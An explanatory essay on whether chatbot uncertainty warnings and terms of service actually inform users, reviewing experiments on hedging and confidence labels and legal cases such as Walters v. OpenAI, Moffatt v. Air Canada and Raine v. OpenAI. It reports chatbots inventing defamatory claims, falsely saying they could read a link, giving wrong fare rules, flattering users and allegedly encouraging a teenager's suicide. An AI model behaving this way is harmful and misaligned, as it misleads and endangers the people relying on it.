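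A more accurate chatbot would have to place its hedges better. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). For impersonal hedges, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, a hedge is worth adding only when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds:

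First person: 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4) = 26%

Impersonal: 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 15.2) = 43%

These thresholds are rough because the analysis behind them was exploratory, and they fall when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Still, they show why a system that is right nine times out of ten can't hedge at random. It has to hedge on answers that are wrong much more often than usual, which requires some information about where it makes errors.

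All of this happened in a scripted task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for a similar reaction in real use. They examined 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each one, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. Another AI model sorted the users' messages into those that accepted the answer, asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed it.

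The odds that users would ask for evidence or confirmation, rather than carry on, were about 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty and 23% higher after one that suggested checking. These are only correlations, and a difficult question may produce both a hedged answer and a sceptical user. The records also contain only what people typed, so someone who consulted a pharmacist before continuing would look the same as someone who believed the answer at once.

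### Marking the doubtful part

A long answer can be right except for one figure. Highlighting the part that needs checking may let the user keep the rest.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) reported an early success with such warnings in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Participants chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, making the roomier car look smaller. In the first experiment, people relied too much on the tool when it was wrong. In the second, some participants saw colour coding on information that might be incorrect. They spotted substantially more errors and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures hardly changed. This was an easy case for highlighting,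 because a car's cargo space is a single number that people can look up.

The effect of a warning also depends on the signal behind it. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two kinds of highlighting for 30 programmers who were using an AI tool to complete code. One marked the code to which the AI had given the lowest probability, and the other marked the code that a separate model predicted a programmer would want to edit. Only the second kind made people faster and their edits more targeted. A model can give a good word a low probability just because several others would also fit. That may be why similar colouring seemed to put people off good advice as well as bad in Bo and colleagues' LSAT experiment.

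Villavicencio and colleagues found a more worrying effect when they compared three displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw a single score for the whole answer, some saw a diagram scoring each step in the reasoning, and some saw the answer with its uncertain words in red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

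People who saw the red words agreed with the AI more often than the control group did (73% against 67%). Perhaps the uncoloured words seemed to have been approved. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the internet for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information".

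The drop in checking may be less serious than it looks, because people who saw the diagram still searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. But none of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the models' overconfident estimates may be part of the reason. If so, the experiment shows the effect of displaying poor estimates in detail.

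A plain label has its own problems. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American AI users each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most versions carried a label, score or phrase expressing high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right.

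People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost the same, 3.77 against 3.62. An unjustified claim of high confidence could therefore roughly cancel out people's suspicion of a wrong answer. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the dose in the right answer. Both answers ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional, so that advice didn't help readers tell them apart.

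Eight interviewees disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." A label meant to guide that person's checking would have led them to skip it.

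### Sources and explanations

A source lets users judge the answer for themselves, even when the system has not detected an error. An explanation usually comes from the same model as the answer, so the explanation for a wrong answer can be just as fluent and just as wrong.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies in an answer also alerted people that it might be unreliable. A company could apply this last finding by telling users when the model has given different answers to the same question.

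Sources can only do this if people look at them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. One participant in Kim and colleagues' 2023 experiment said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

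An answer can also appeal to authority without providing a source. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers that users could have checked appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The gap is probably smaller than these figures imply, because the researchers' word search wrongly counted some ordinary phrases as appeals to authority and the saved conversations had lost some links that users saw on screen. After the researchers corrected for the miscounted phrases, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

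Martin-Boyle and colleagues' PaperTrail system does much of the checking for the user. It breaks a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, matches them, and shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims it leaves out. Twenty-six researchers used both PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with citations, and edited AI-written text. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its text measurably more.

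The researchers who took part may have been too busy to act on their doubts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that participants kept relying on the AI's text to avoid a mentally demanding task, and participants found the interface cluttered. The measure of reliance is also crude, because it only counts how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the AI's text into the edited version. Correcting a dose from 500 mg to 100 mg changes one character, so a participant could have fixed the most dangerous error in the text and still appeared to rely on the AI almost completely. Rewriting a harmless sentence in another style might change fifty characters.

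### Known weaknesses and thinking prompts

Developers can also warn users about kinds of question that a system handles badly. They find these through testing, so the system doesn't have to detect its own errors as it makes them. For the search tool that misreported the 4Runner, the warning might have read, "This tool often confuses cargo space with the seats up and the seats down." It would appear only when someone asked about cargo space, so they would know what to check.

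Blanchard and colleagues' review found that descriptions of a model's known failures helped people catch errors across three kinds of task, which makes this one of the more promising methods. However, developers can describe only the failures they have found, and a new version of the model may fix some of them and introduce others. Microsoft already publishes this kind of information in its transparency note for Copilot, which says, for example, that the product works best in English. That sentence would be more likely to help someone who asks a question in another language if it appeared with the answer.

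Thinking prompts require no knowledge of the answer. They slow people down or make them commit to their own view before accepting the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos called such steps cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they can reduce overreliance. Biswas and Lin note that this benefit requires more effort from people.

A prompt to think takes users effort whether the answer is right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people who are less inclined to think hard are more likely to overrely on AI. They may also be the quickest to click past such a prompt. These prompts seem most reasonable where the subject is dangerous enough to justify a delay on every answer, such as medicine doses.

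### Who checks, and when

A good warning would make people check more when the answer is more likely to be wrong. At present, checking seems to depend more on the person than on the answer.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two consulted a source other than AI for every question, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they did.

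People checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. But they were poor judges of this, since the same belief also led them to reject many right answers. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make their final answers more accurate. The researchers chose questions with confusing search results, so that result may not apply to simpler facts. They also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished very quickly, so the study probably understates how many users never check.

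People report more checking in surveys than browser records show. In Pyae (2026), *Verification Without Distrust*, 67% of 153 frequent chatbot users said they double-checked information before acting on it. They mentioned checking facts and numbers most often, and creative ideas less. Pyae found no link between checking and trust, whereas Yazan and colleagues did. Most of Pyae's respondents were students, many in computing or engineering, and each answered a single question about checking, so the survey is weaker evidence than the browser records.

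People also seem to overstate how much they check. In the 2023 medical experiment, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they had logged clicks on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources.

Warren and colleagues asked 1,000 American users when they would most like to know that a chatbot was unsure. For health, 79% called this important, the highest share for any use, while the lowest was 42%, for role-playing and entertainment. Yet only 39% gave high stakes as a reason for checking, and asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways to check. These answers support showing warnings automatically, at least for medical questions.

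### What the warnings cost

In the experiments, people spent a little more time on hedged questions. With impersonal hedges, they spent 2.23 minutes on a hedged question and 1.84 minutes on an unhedged one, a difference of about 23 seconds. Outside a study, checking a medical answer properly could mean waiting days for an appointment.

False reassurance could be more serious. Once some answers carry warnings, users may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Suppose someone checks half of a chatbot's answers at random and that checking always reveals an error. Out of 100 errors, they miss 50. The company then introduces warnings, and they start checking only the answers that carry one:

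Warnings that catch 80 errors: 100 − 80 = 20 missed

Warnings that catch 30 errors: 100 − 30 = 70 missed

The warnings make this person safer only if they flag a larger share of the errors than the person was already checking. For the 63 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who never looked beyond AI sources, almost any warning they heeded would help. The 82 who looked up every question could only lose accuracy by checking less, though they would save time.

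The medical experiment is somewhat reassuring here, because hedging some answers didn't make the AI's unhedged errors more convincing. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time and those in the impersonal group 32.8%, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. But the experiment used eight questions and placed the hedges at random, so people had no reason to learn that they could trust answers without one. They might learn this over months of using a chatbot whose warnings were usually right.

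Companies also have commercial reasons to make chatbots sound confident. First-person hedges improved accuracy the most, but they also lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. Impersonal hedges helped less but did not lower that desire, so a company that cared only about keeping users would choose the less effective wording. Friendliness creates a similar conflict. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that used emojis and called each question "amazing" led people to agree with its wrong answers more often.

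Signalling high confidence can also lose a company customers. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a wrong answer marked as high confidence would probably make them stop using AI. In the experiment, after the researchers told people whether the answer had been right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence signal and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The drop was larger in the first group partly because high confidence had raised their expectations. But a company loses trust this way only when users discover the error, and those who trust chatbots most are the least likely to check.

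## When courts treat terms as notice of a risk

In most of the warning experiments, people had the warning in front of them. But a company defending a lawsuit may rely on a warning in terms that the user accepted at sign-up but never opened. Contract law determines whether the user agreed to those terms, while whether the company warned the user of a danger is mostly a matter of tort law, which deals with compensation for harm.

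### How people accept terms they have not read

American courts judge agreement by a person's conduct. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the western United States, explained in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) that people can accept a contract by doing something they have reason to know the other side will take as agreement. The company doesn't have to prove that the customer read the terms, or even knew about them. Under the same court's test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a company that can't show actual knowledge must show that its website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and that the customer did something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously signalled agreement.

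The case that shaped this test, *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), concerned free software. Visitors clicked a "Download" button but had to scroll down the page to see the only mention of licence terms. The federal appeals court in New York held that a reasonably prudent person would not have known about the terms, so visitors did not accept them by clicking the button.

The same court ruled for the company in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017). Uber's sign-up screen was uncluttered and fitted on a phone without scrolling. It had a notice below the registration button, with a link, that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms. The court held that a reasonable smartphone user would have seen the notice and understood what registering meant. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the terms in *Berman* because the notice was in tiny grey type and the links were the same grey.

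The design of the sign-up page therefore matters a great deal. *Chabolla* distinguishes four kinds of online contract:

| Type | How the user supposedly agrees | How courts usually respond |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | By using the site | They refuse to enforce it |
| Sign-in wrap | By signing up or continuing on a page that links to the terms | It depends on the design |
| Clickwrap | By ticking a box or clicking "I agree" when the site presents the terms | They enforce it |
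| Scrollwrap | By scrolling through the whole text and then agreeing | They usually enforce it |

Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes from ClassPass in January 2020. The company paused its charges during the pandemic, and she sued after it resumed them. Three of the screens she saw had a line about the terms in small grey type with a blue link. On the second of these, the line read "By signing up you agree", but the button below it was labelled "Continue". On the third, she supposedly agreed by clicking "Redeem now". The Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that she had never unambiguously accepted the terms.

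The dissenting judge, Jay Bybee, thought the customer had received three conspicuous notices and agreed three times. He warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results", as the National Law Review reports. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit again found no contract, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, which concerned a website where people pay for answers from experts. But a lower court later held that another ClassPass customer had agreed to the terms. According to *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, that customer created an account by logging in through Facebook and clicked a button after seeing a link in bold, underlined type.

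Courts consider whether a transaction would lead people to expect continuing terms. This helps chatbot companies in such disputes, because people are more likely to expect those terms when they open an account than when they buy something once. If the sign-up page had a clear notice beside the button, a court would probably hold Winters to OpenAI's terms even if he had never opened them.

That would still be little evidence that OpenAI had warned him. *Specht*, *Meyer*, *Berman* and *Chabolla* were all about arbitration clauses, and the only question was whether the customer could sue in court. The courts required notice only that terms existed. A company can meet that requirement with a large blue link to a long document, even if nothing on the page mentions a danger. Meyer may have known no more about what was in Uber's terms than Chabolla knew about ClassPass's.

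Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California recently refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. The users accuse Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Similarly, the refusal affects where they can pursue their claims and has no bearing on what they knew about ChatGPT's errors.

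### What changes for minors

In most American states, people can cancel most contracts they made while under 18, up to a reasonable time after turning 18. The main exceptions are contracts for necessities, such as food. A teenager might therefore escape a chatbot's arbitration clause or liability limit even if the sign-up page met every condition above.

Cancelling can be harder than the rule suggests. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a girl had joined Snapchat at 11, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that an arbitrator, not a judge, should decide whether her age released her from the agreement. Courts have also disagreed about whether young people can keep using a service while rejecting the terms they dislike.

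Cancelling a contract doesn't settle whether the company gave an adequate warning, because the company could still argue that the text told the teenager about the danger. But if a company knows that many of its users are teenagers, its warnings have to suit them, and a clause in a contract they will probably never open is a poor way to reach them.

### What makes a warning adequate

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under its rules, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Whether a warning is adequate depends on its content, how easy it is to understand, how forcefully it is expressed and who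 is likely to use the product. Sellers have no duty to warn of obvious or generally known dangers.

An AI company could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. This is a reasonable answer to someone who complains that the company never mentioned errors, but it is weaker against someone in Winters's position. A person may know that chatbots sometimes invent court cases without realising that a fluent, reassuring answer about a symptom could keep them from going to hospital in time.

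The law also distinguishes a badly worded warning from a badly placed one. In *Rhodes v. Interstate Battery* (1984), a man who had not read the warning on a car battery lit a match near it, and the battery exploded. A federal appeals court applying Georgia law held that his failure to read the warning did not necessarily defeat his claim, because he could argue that the manufacturer had not done enough to bring it to his attention. Someone who never read a warning can't easily blame its wording, but can blame the company for putting it where few people would look. This reasoning counts heavily against disclosing AI risks only in buried terms of service.

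A plaintiff must usually show that a better warning would have made a difference, though some states presume that people would have heeded one. The experiments could help AI companies on this point. If the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice, a company could argue that a more prominent version would not have prevented the plaintiff's harm either. The plaintiff could reply that an adequate warning would have been more specific and would have appeared with the dangerous answer. The same evidence supports a different claim, that the company should have changed the product because it had reason to know that warnings would not work.

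These rules matter only if a court treats the chatbot as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a companion chatbot to proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The two are hard to separate when the alleged design flaw is a tendency to give certain kinds of answers.

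### When the company should have changed the design

A warning that leaves much of a danger in place is not a substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted. The *Restatement* treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), a garbage truck's compacting panel injured a refuse worker. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a designer can't avoid liability merely by warning of a serious injury that a slight change to the machine would prevent.

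A guard on a machine protects even people who are too tired or distracted to heed a warning. Similarly, a chatbot that asked about breathlessness or chest pain before reassuring someone would protect users who had never seen a warning label.

The difficulty is proving that a better design was available. A chatbot that refused every medical question would give fewer dangerous answers but would also withhold many useful ones. ChatGPT's early reminders to consult a healthcare provider, which Winters's lawyers say later stopped, may be a more practical comparison. If they did stop, Winters could argue that OpenAI only had to keep an existing safeguard working.

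Accepting the terms would not necessarily defeat such a claim. Under the *Restatement*, a seller of new products can't use a disclaimer or a buyer's waiver to block an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury. An AI company's terms may therefore bind a user in a subscription dispute even though their limit on liability has no effect on an injury claim. That protection depends on state law and on whether the chatbot counts as a product.

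### The new European rules

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), Europe's new law on defective products, settles part of that uncertainty. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. The consolidated text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, whether or not they charge for them. Member states have until 9 December that year to bring their national laws into line.

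A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including labelling and instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. Warnings are therefore relevant, but the preamble says they "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". It adds that companies can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by people who aren't concentrating and the predictable behaviour of children.

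The sentence about warnings is in recital 31, not in an article. Recitals explain how to interpret a directive but don't create duties of their own. A company could still argue that a clear, prominent warning changed the level of safety the public was entitled to expect. It would have much less success with a clause in its terms, because the test concerns the expectations of the public at large, and most people have never opened the terms.

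Article 15 bars companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person under the directive. A cap such as the $100 in OpenAI's terms would have no effect on a successful claim of this kind, however clearly the user had agreed to it.

Ignoring a warning can still reduce what someone recovers. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the harm. A user who saw an urgent instruction to go to hospital and stayed at home might lose part of a claim. A court would find it much harder to fault someone for not opening the terms, although the directive does not define fault for this purpose.

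The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost savings by following a chatbot's investment advice would need a different legal basis. Claimants must generally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

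It is also unclear how far the directive covers a false answer. Its preamble says information is not a product and gives media files and e-books as examples. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a column did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes.

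An AI company could argue that a chatbot's false answer is likewise just information. The better reply seems to be that the newspaper only printed advice somebody had written, while a chatbot's software produces the advice. According to the directive's preamble, software can cause damage through its execution. On that view, the defect is in the system that generates dangerous answers. But the directive is not explicit on this point, so courts will have to decide.

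The starting date may cause disputes too. ChatGPT was on the European market long before December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to products on the market before then. But a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software update can be enough. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a hazard, increase one or change the nature of one. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might meet that definition, but a minor update probably would not.

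### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the user who knew better

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot's disclaimers came from a defamation case in Georgia. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. None of this was true, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

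According to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the court gave three independent reasons why the claim failed. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes them: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual harm. The disclaimers were mostly relevant to how a reader would have understood the output.

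Riehl had much more than the terms to make him doubt the answer. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which gives the company's side, describes what he had seen and what he knew.

| Reason for doubt | What it told Riehl | Did it concern this answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use, accepted twice | Output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" | No |
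| Notice at sign-up or login | ChatGPT might generate incorrect information | No |
| Line below the text box | ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" | No |
| ChatGPT's replies | It could not open the link, and its knowledge ended in September 2021 | Yes |
| Riehl's own knowledge | He had the real complaint and knew that Walters did not manage the foundation's money | Yes |
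| Earlier experience | ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before | No |

The court mentioned the terms but did not consider whether they would have been enough on their own. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists them as one of several disclaimers, alongside the warnings in the chat and the admission by Riehl, the user, that he knew the output was false. Judge Tracie Cason described a reasonable user "like Riehl", who had been warned repeatedly and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes her observation that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link.

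Even the warnings in ChatGPT's answers were less clear than this suggests. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online, then apologised and gave a false summary of the document. When Riehl asked again whether it could read the link, it replied that it could. He testified that at one point he suspected the output might describe another lawsuit against Walters and searched online for one. OpenAI argued that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. But Riehl's testimony shows that a sceptical user with the real document in front of him could still wonder whether part of a false answer was true.

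Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI, saying in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* that it is hard to imagine a defendant showing more awareness that it was spreading false information. The court disagreed, because knowing that a product sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is probably false. That distinction makes sense in defamation law, where Walters, as a public figure, had to prove the more specific kind of knowledge. The distinction would help OpenAI less in a product liability case, where a company can be required to act because it knows about a danger in general.

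The ruling has other limits as a guide to whether terms inform users. It came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. The warnings went to Riehl, not the injured person, so the court had to decide how Riehl would understand a statement about someone else, not whether OpenAI had adequately warned a user about harm to himself. According to Goldman's blog, if disclaimers alone could defeat defamation claims over AI output, there would be little point in bringing more of them.

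In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counted the eighth and ninth libel cases over AI output in American courts. The plaintiffs allege that AI summaries exaggerated accusations made in real documents. A reader would be less likely to notice that than Riehl was to notice an invented lawsuit against his friend, so a court could reasonably give the disclaimers less weight.

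### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and the correct page behind a link

A Canadian case from the previous year reached the opposite result because the customer had no reason to doubt the chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare and later asked for a refund.

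In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and that Moffatt, a customer, could have found the correct information elsewhere on its site. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was the difference in fares.

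The chatbot's wrong answer included a link to a page with the correct fare rule. If that link did not make Moffatt's reliance on the answer unreasonable, a warning several clicks away in a contract seems even less likely to do so. But the linked page did not warn that the chatbot might be wrong, so the decision doesn't show how the tribunal would have treated a prominent notice telling customers to check the chatbot's answers.

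Air Canada said that its tariff, the contract governing its flights, protected it, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant pages. The tribunal held that the airline had not proved this defence, and did not decide whether the clauses would have protected the airline.

The results in *Walters* and *Moffatt* are easy to reconcile. Riehl had the original document and had seen ChatGPT invent things, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own prices, which he could reasonably expect it to know. A person asking a general chatbot about a symptom falls somewhere between the two. The company has told them that errors are possible, but they usually have no document like Riehl's to check the answer against.

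### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the newer lawsuits

OpenAI has also cited its terms in defending a lawsuit over a death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on self-harm before his death.

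In its response that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said he had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the product for self-harm. The company also cited the clause in which users agree not to treat output as their only source of truth. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's rules about age and self-harm restrict what users may do but don't describe any danger in the product. A user's breach of these rules helps OpenAI's defence mainly if the company could not have foreseen it, and a company can easily foresee that teenagers will sign up without asking their parents. The clause about relying on output contains a warning about false information, but not about the risk that a long conversation could make a suicidal person worse.

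The referrals are much better evidence that OpenAI tried to reach Adam. They appeared in the conversation when he was in danger and offered him something else to do. In those respects they resemble the warnings that worked best in the experiments. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work. He also said the company had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when, according to the family, ChatGPT encouraged him and offered to write a suicide note.

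If the family can prove this, an older California case may help them. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a drug company had printed warnings about an antibiotic but promoted it so heavily that doctors kept prescribing it too freely. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the promotion had cancelled out the warnings. The Raines could similarly argue that ChatGPT's other replies cancelled out its referrals. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count doesn't separate harmful mentions from referrals to a crisis line, which may also mention suicide. A court would need to read the conversations to judge whether the referrals were still a real warning by the end.

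The number of referrals could also count against OpenAI. Each one suggests that the software had detected a sign of danger, so the family can ask why the conversation continued as it did. This resembles Walters's argument that a warning proves knowledge, but is stronger because the signs came from one identifiable user over time.

None of the rulings described here decides whether terms or referrals defeat a claim like the Raines', and more cases have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother has sued in California over her daughter's death. Winters's case is also in California, in state court, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In one week of October 2026, private plaintiffs filed five new complaints against OpenAI and state attorneys general filed eight, according to *Another Week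 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

One pending case raises a different duty to warn. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Terms of service do little to settle that question, because people in danger from a chatbot's user may never have used the chatbot or accepted its terms.

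## What regulators require AI companies to show users

Courts usually consider a warning after someone has been harmed, but regulators can object to a missing one before any user acts on a false answer. They have several times challenged disclosures that were hard to find, first in cases about personal data and more recently in cases about chatbots. But the on-screen notices they have asked AI companies to show are usually no more specific than the label in Winters's chats.

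### Two cases from before chatbots

In 2007 the American retailer Sears began offering visitors to its websites $10 to join an online community and install "research" software. Sears told them the software would confidentially track their "online browsing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, alleged that it tracked nearly everything they did on the internet. The FTC's summary of the case lists online bank statements, drug prescription records, library borrowing histories and the subject lines of emails. According to the FTC's analysis of the order (2009), Sears disclosed this only in a lengthy licence agreement. People reached the agreement at the end of a multi-step registration, and Research Live's *FTC raps Sears over website tracking software* reports that the tracking notice was in the 75th line.

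The FTC charged Sears with deception, and Sears settled. The legal news site Mondaq notes that the proposed settlement included no finding of wrongdoing, and that the FTC had acted against a company that had fully disclosed the tracking. Sears had to destroy the data. If it distributed tracking software again, it would have to describe the tracking prominently, before installation and "separate from any user license agreement", according to the FTC release quoted in eWeek's *Sears Settles FTC Spyware Charges*.

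The case is a useful but limited precedent. The phrase "online browsing" led people to underestimate the tracking, and the FTC did not accept that the licence agreement corrected that impression. A company that advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice, and admitted only in its terms that the advice might be wrong, would be in a similar position. It is less clear what the FTC would do about a company that made no such promise but did not mention possible errors on screen.

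In January 2019, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google 50 million euros under the General Data Protection Regulation. Google had published the required information for people setting up an account on an Android phone, but scattered it across several documents. The CNIL found that people sometimes needed five or six steps to reach a particular piece of it, and that some descriptions were too vague to show how extensively Google used their data. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

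In the French decision, unlike in the Sears settlement, the CNIL found that the company had broken the law. It could rely on a specific rule that information about personal data must be "easily accessible". That rule covers what an AI company does with people's conversations, but it doesn't require a warning that the AI's answers may be false.

### Italy's hallucination cases

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, used general consumer law to deal with false answers from AI. It investigated China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral and NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. It was concerned that the companies did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, meaning plausible output that is false or invented.

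AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), from the Italian communications authority, repeats the allegations the AGCM made when it opened the DeepSeek case in April 2025. According to these allegations, the only notice in DeepSeek's chat window read "AI-generated, for reference only", and it was in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages allegedly had no warning about hallucinations.

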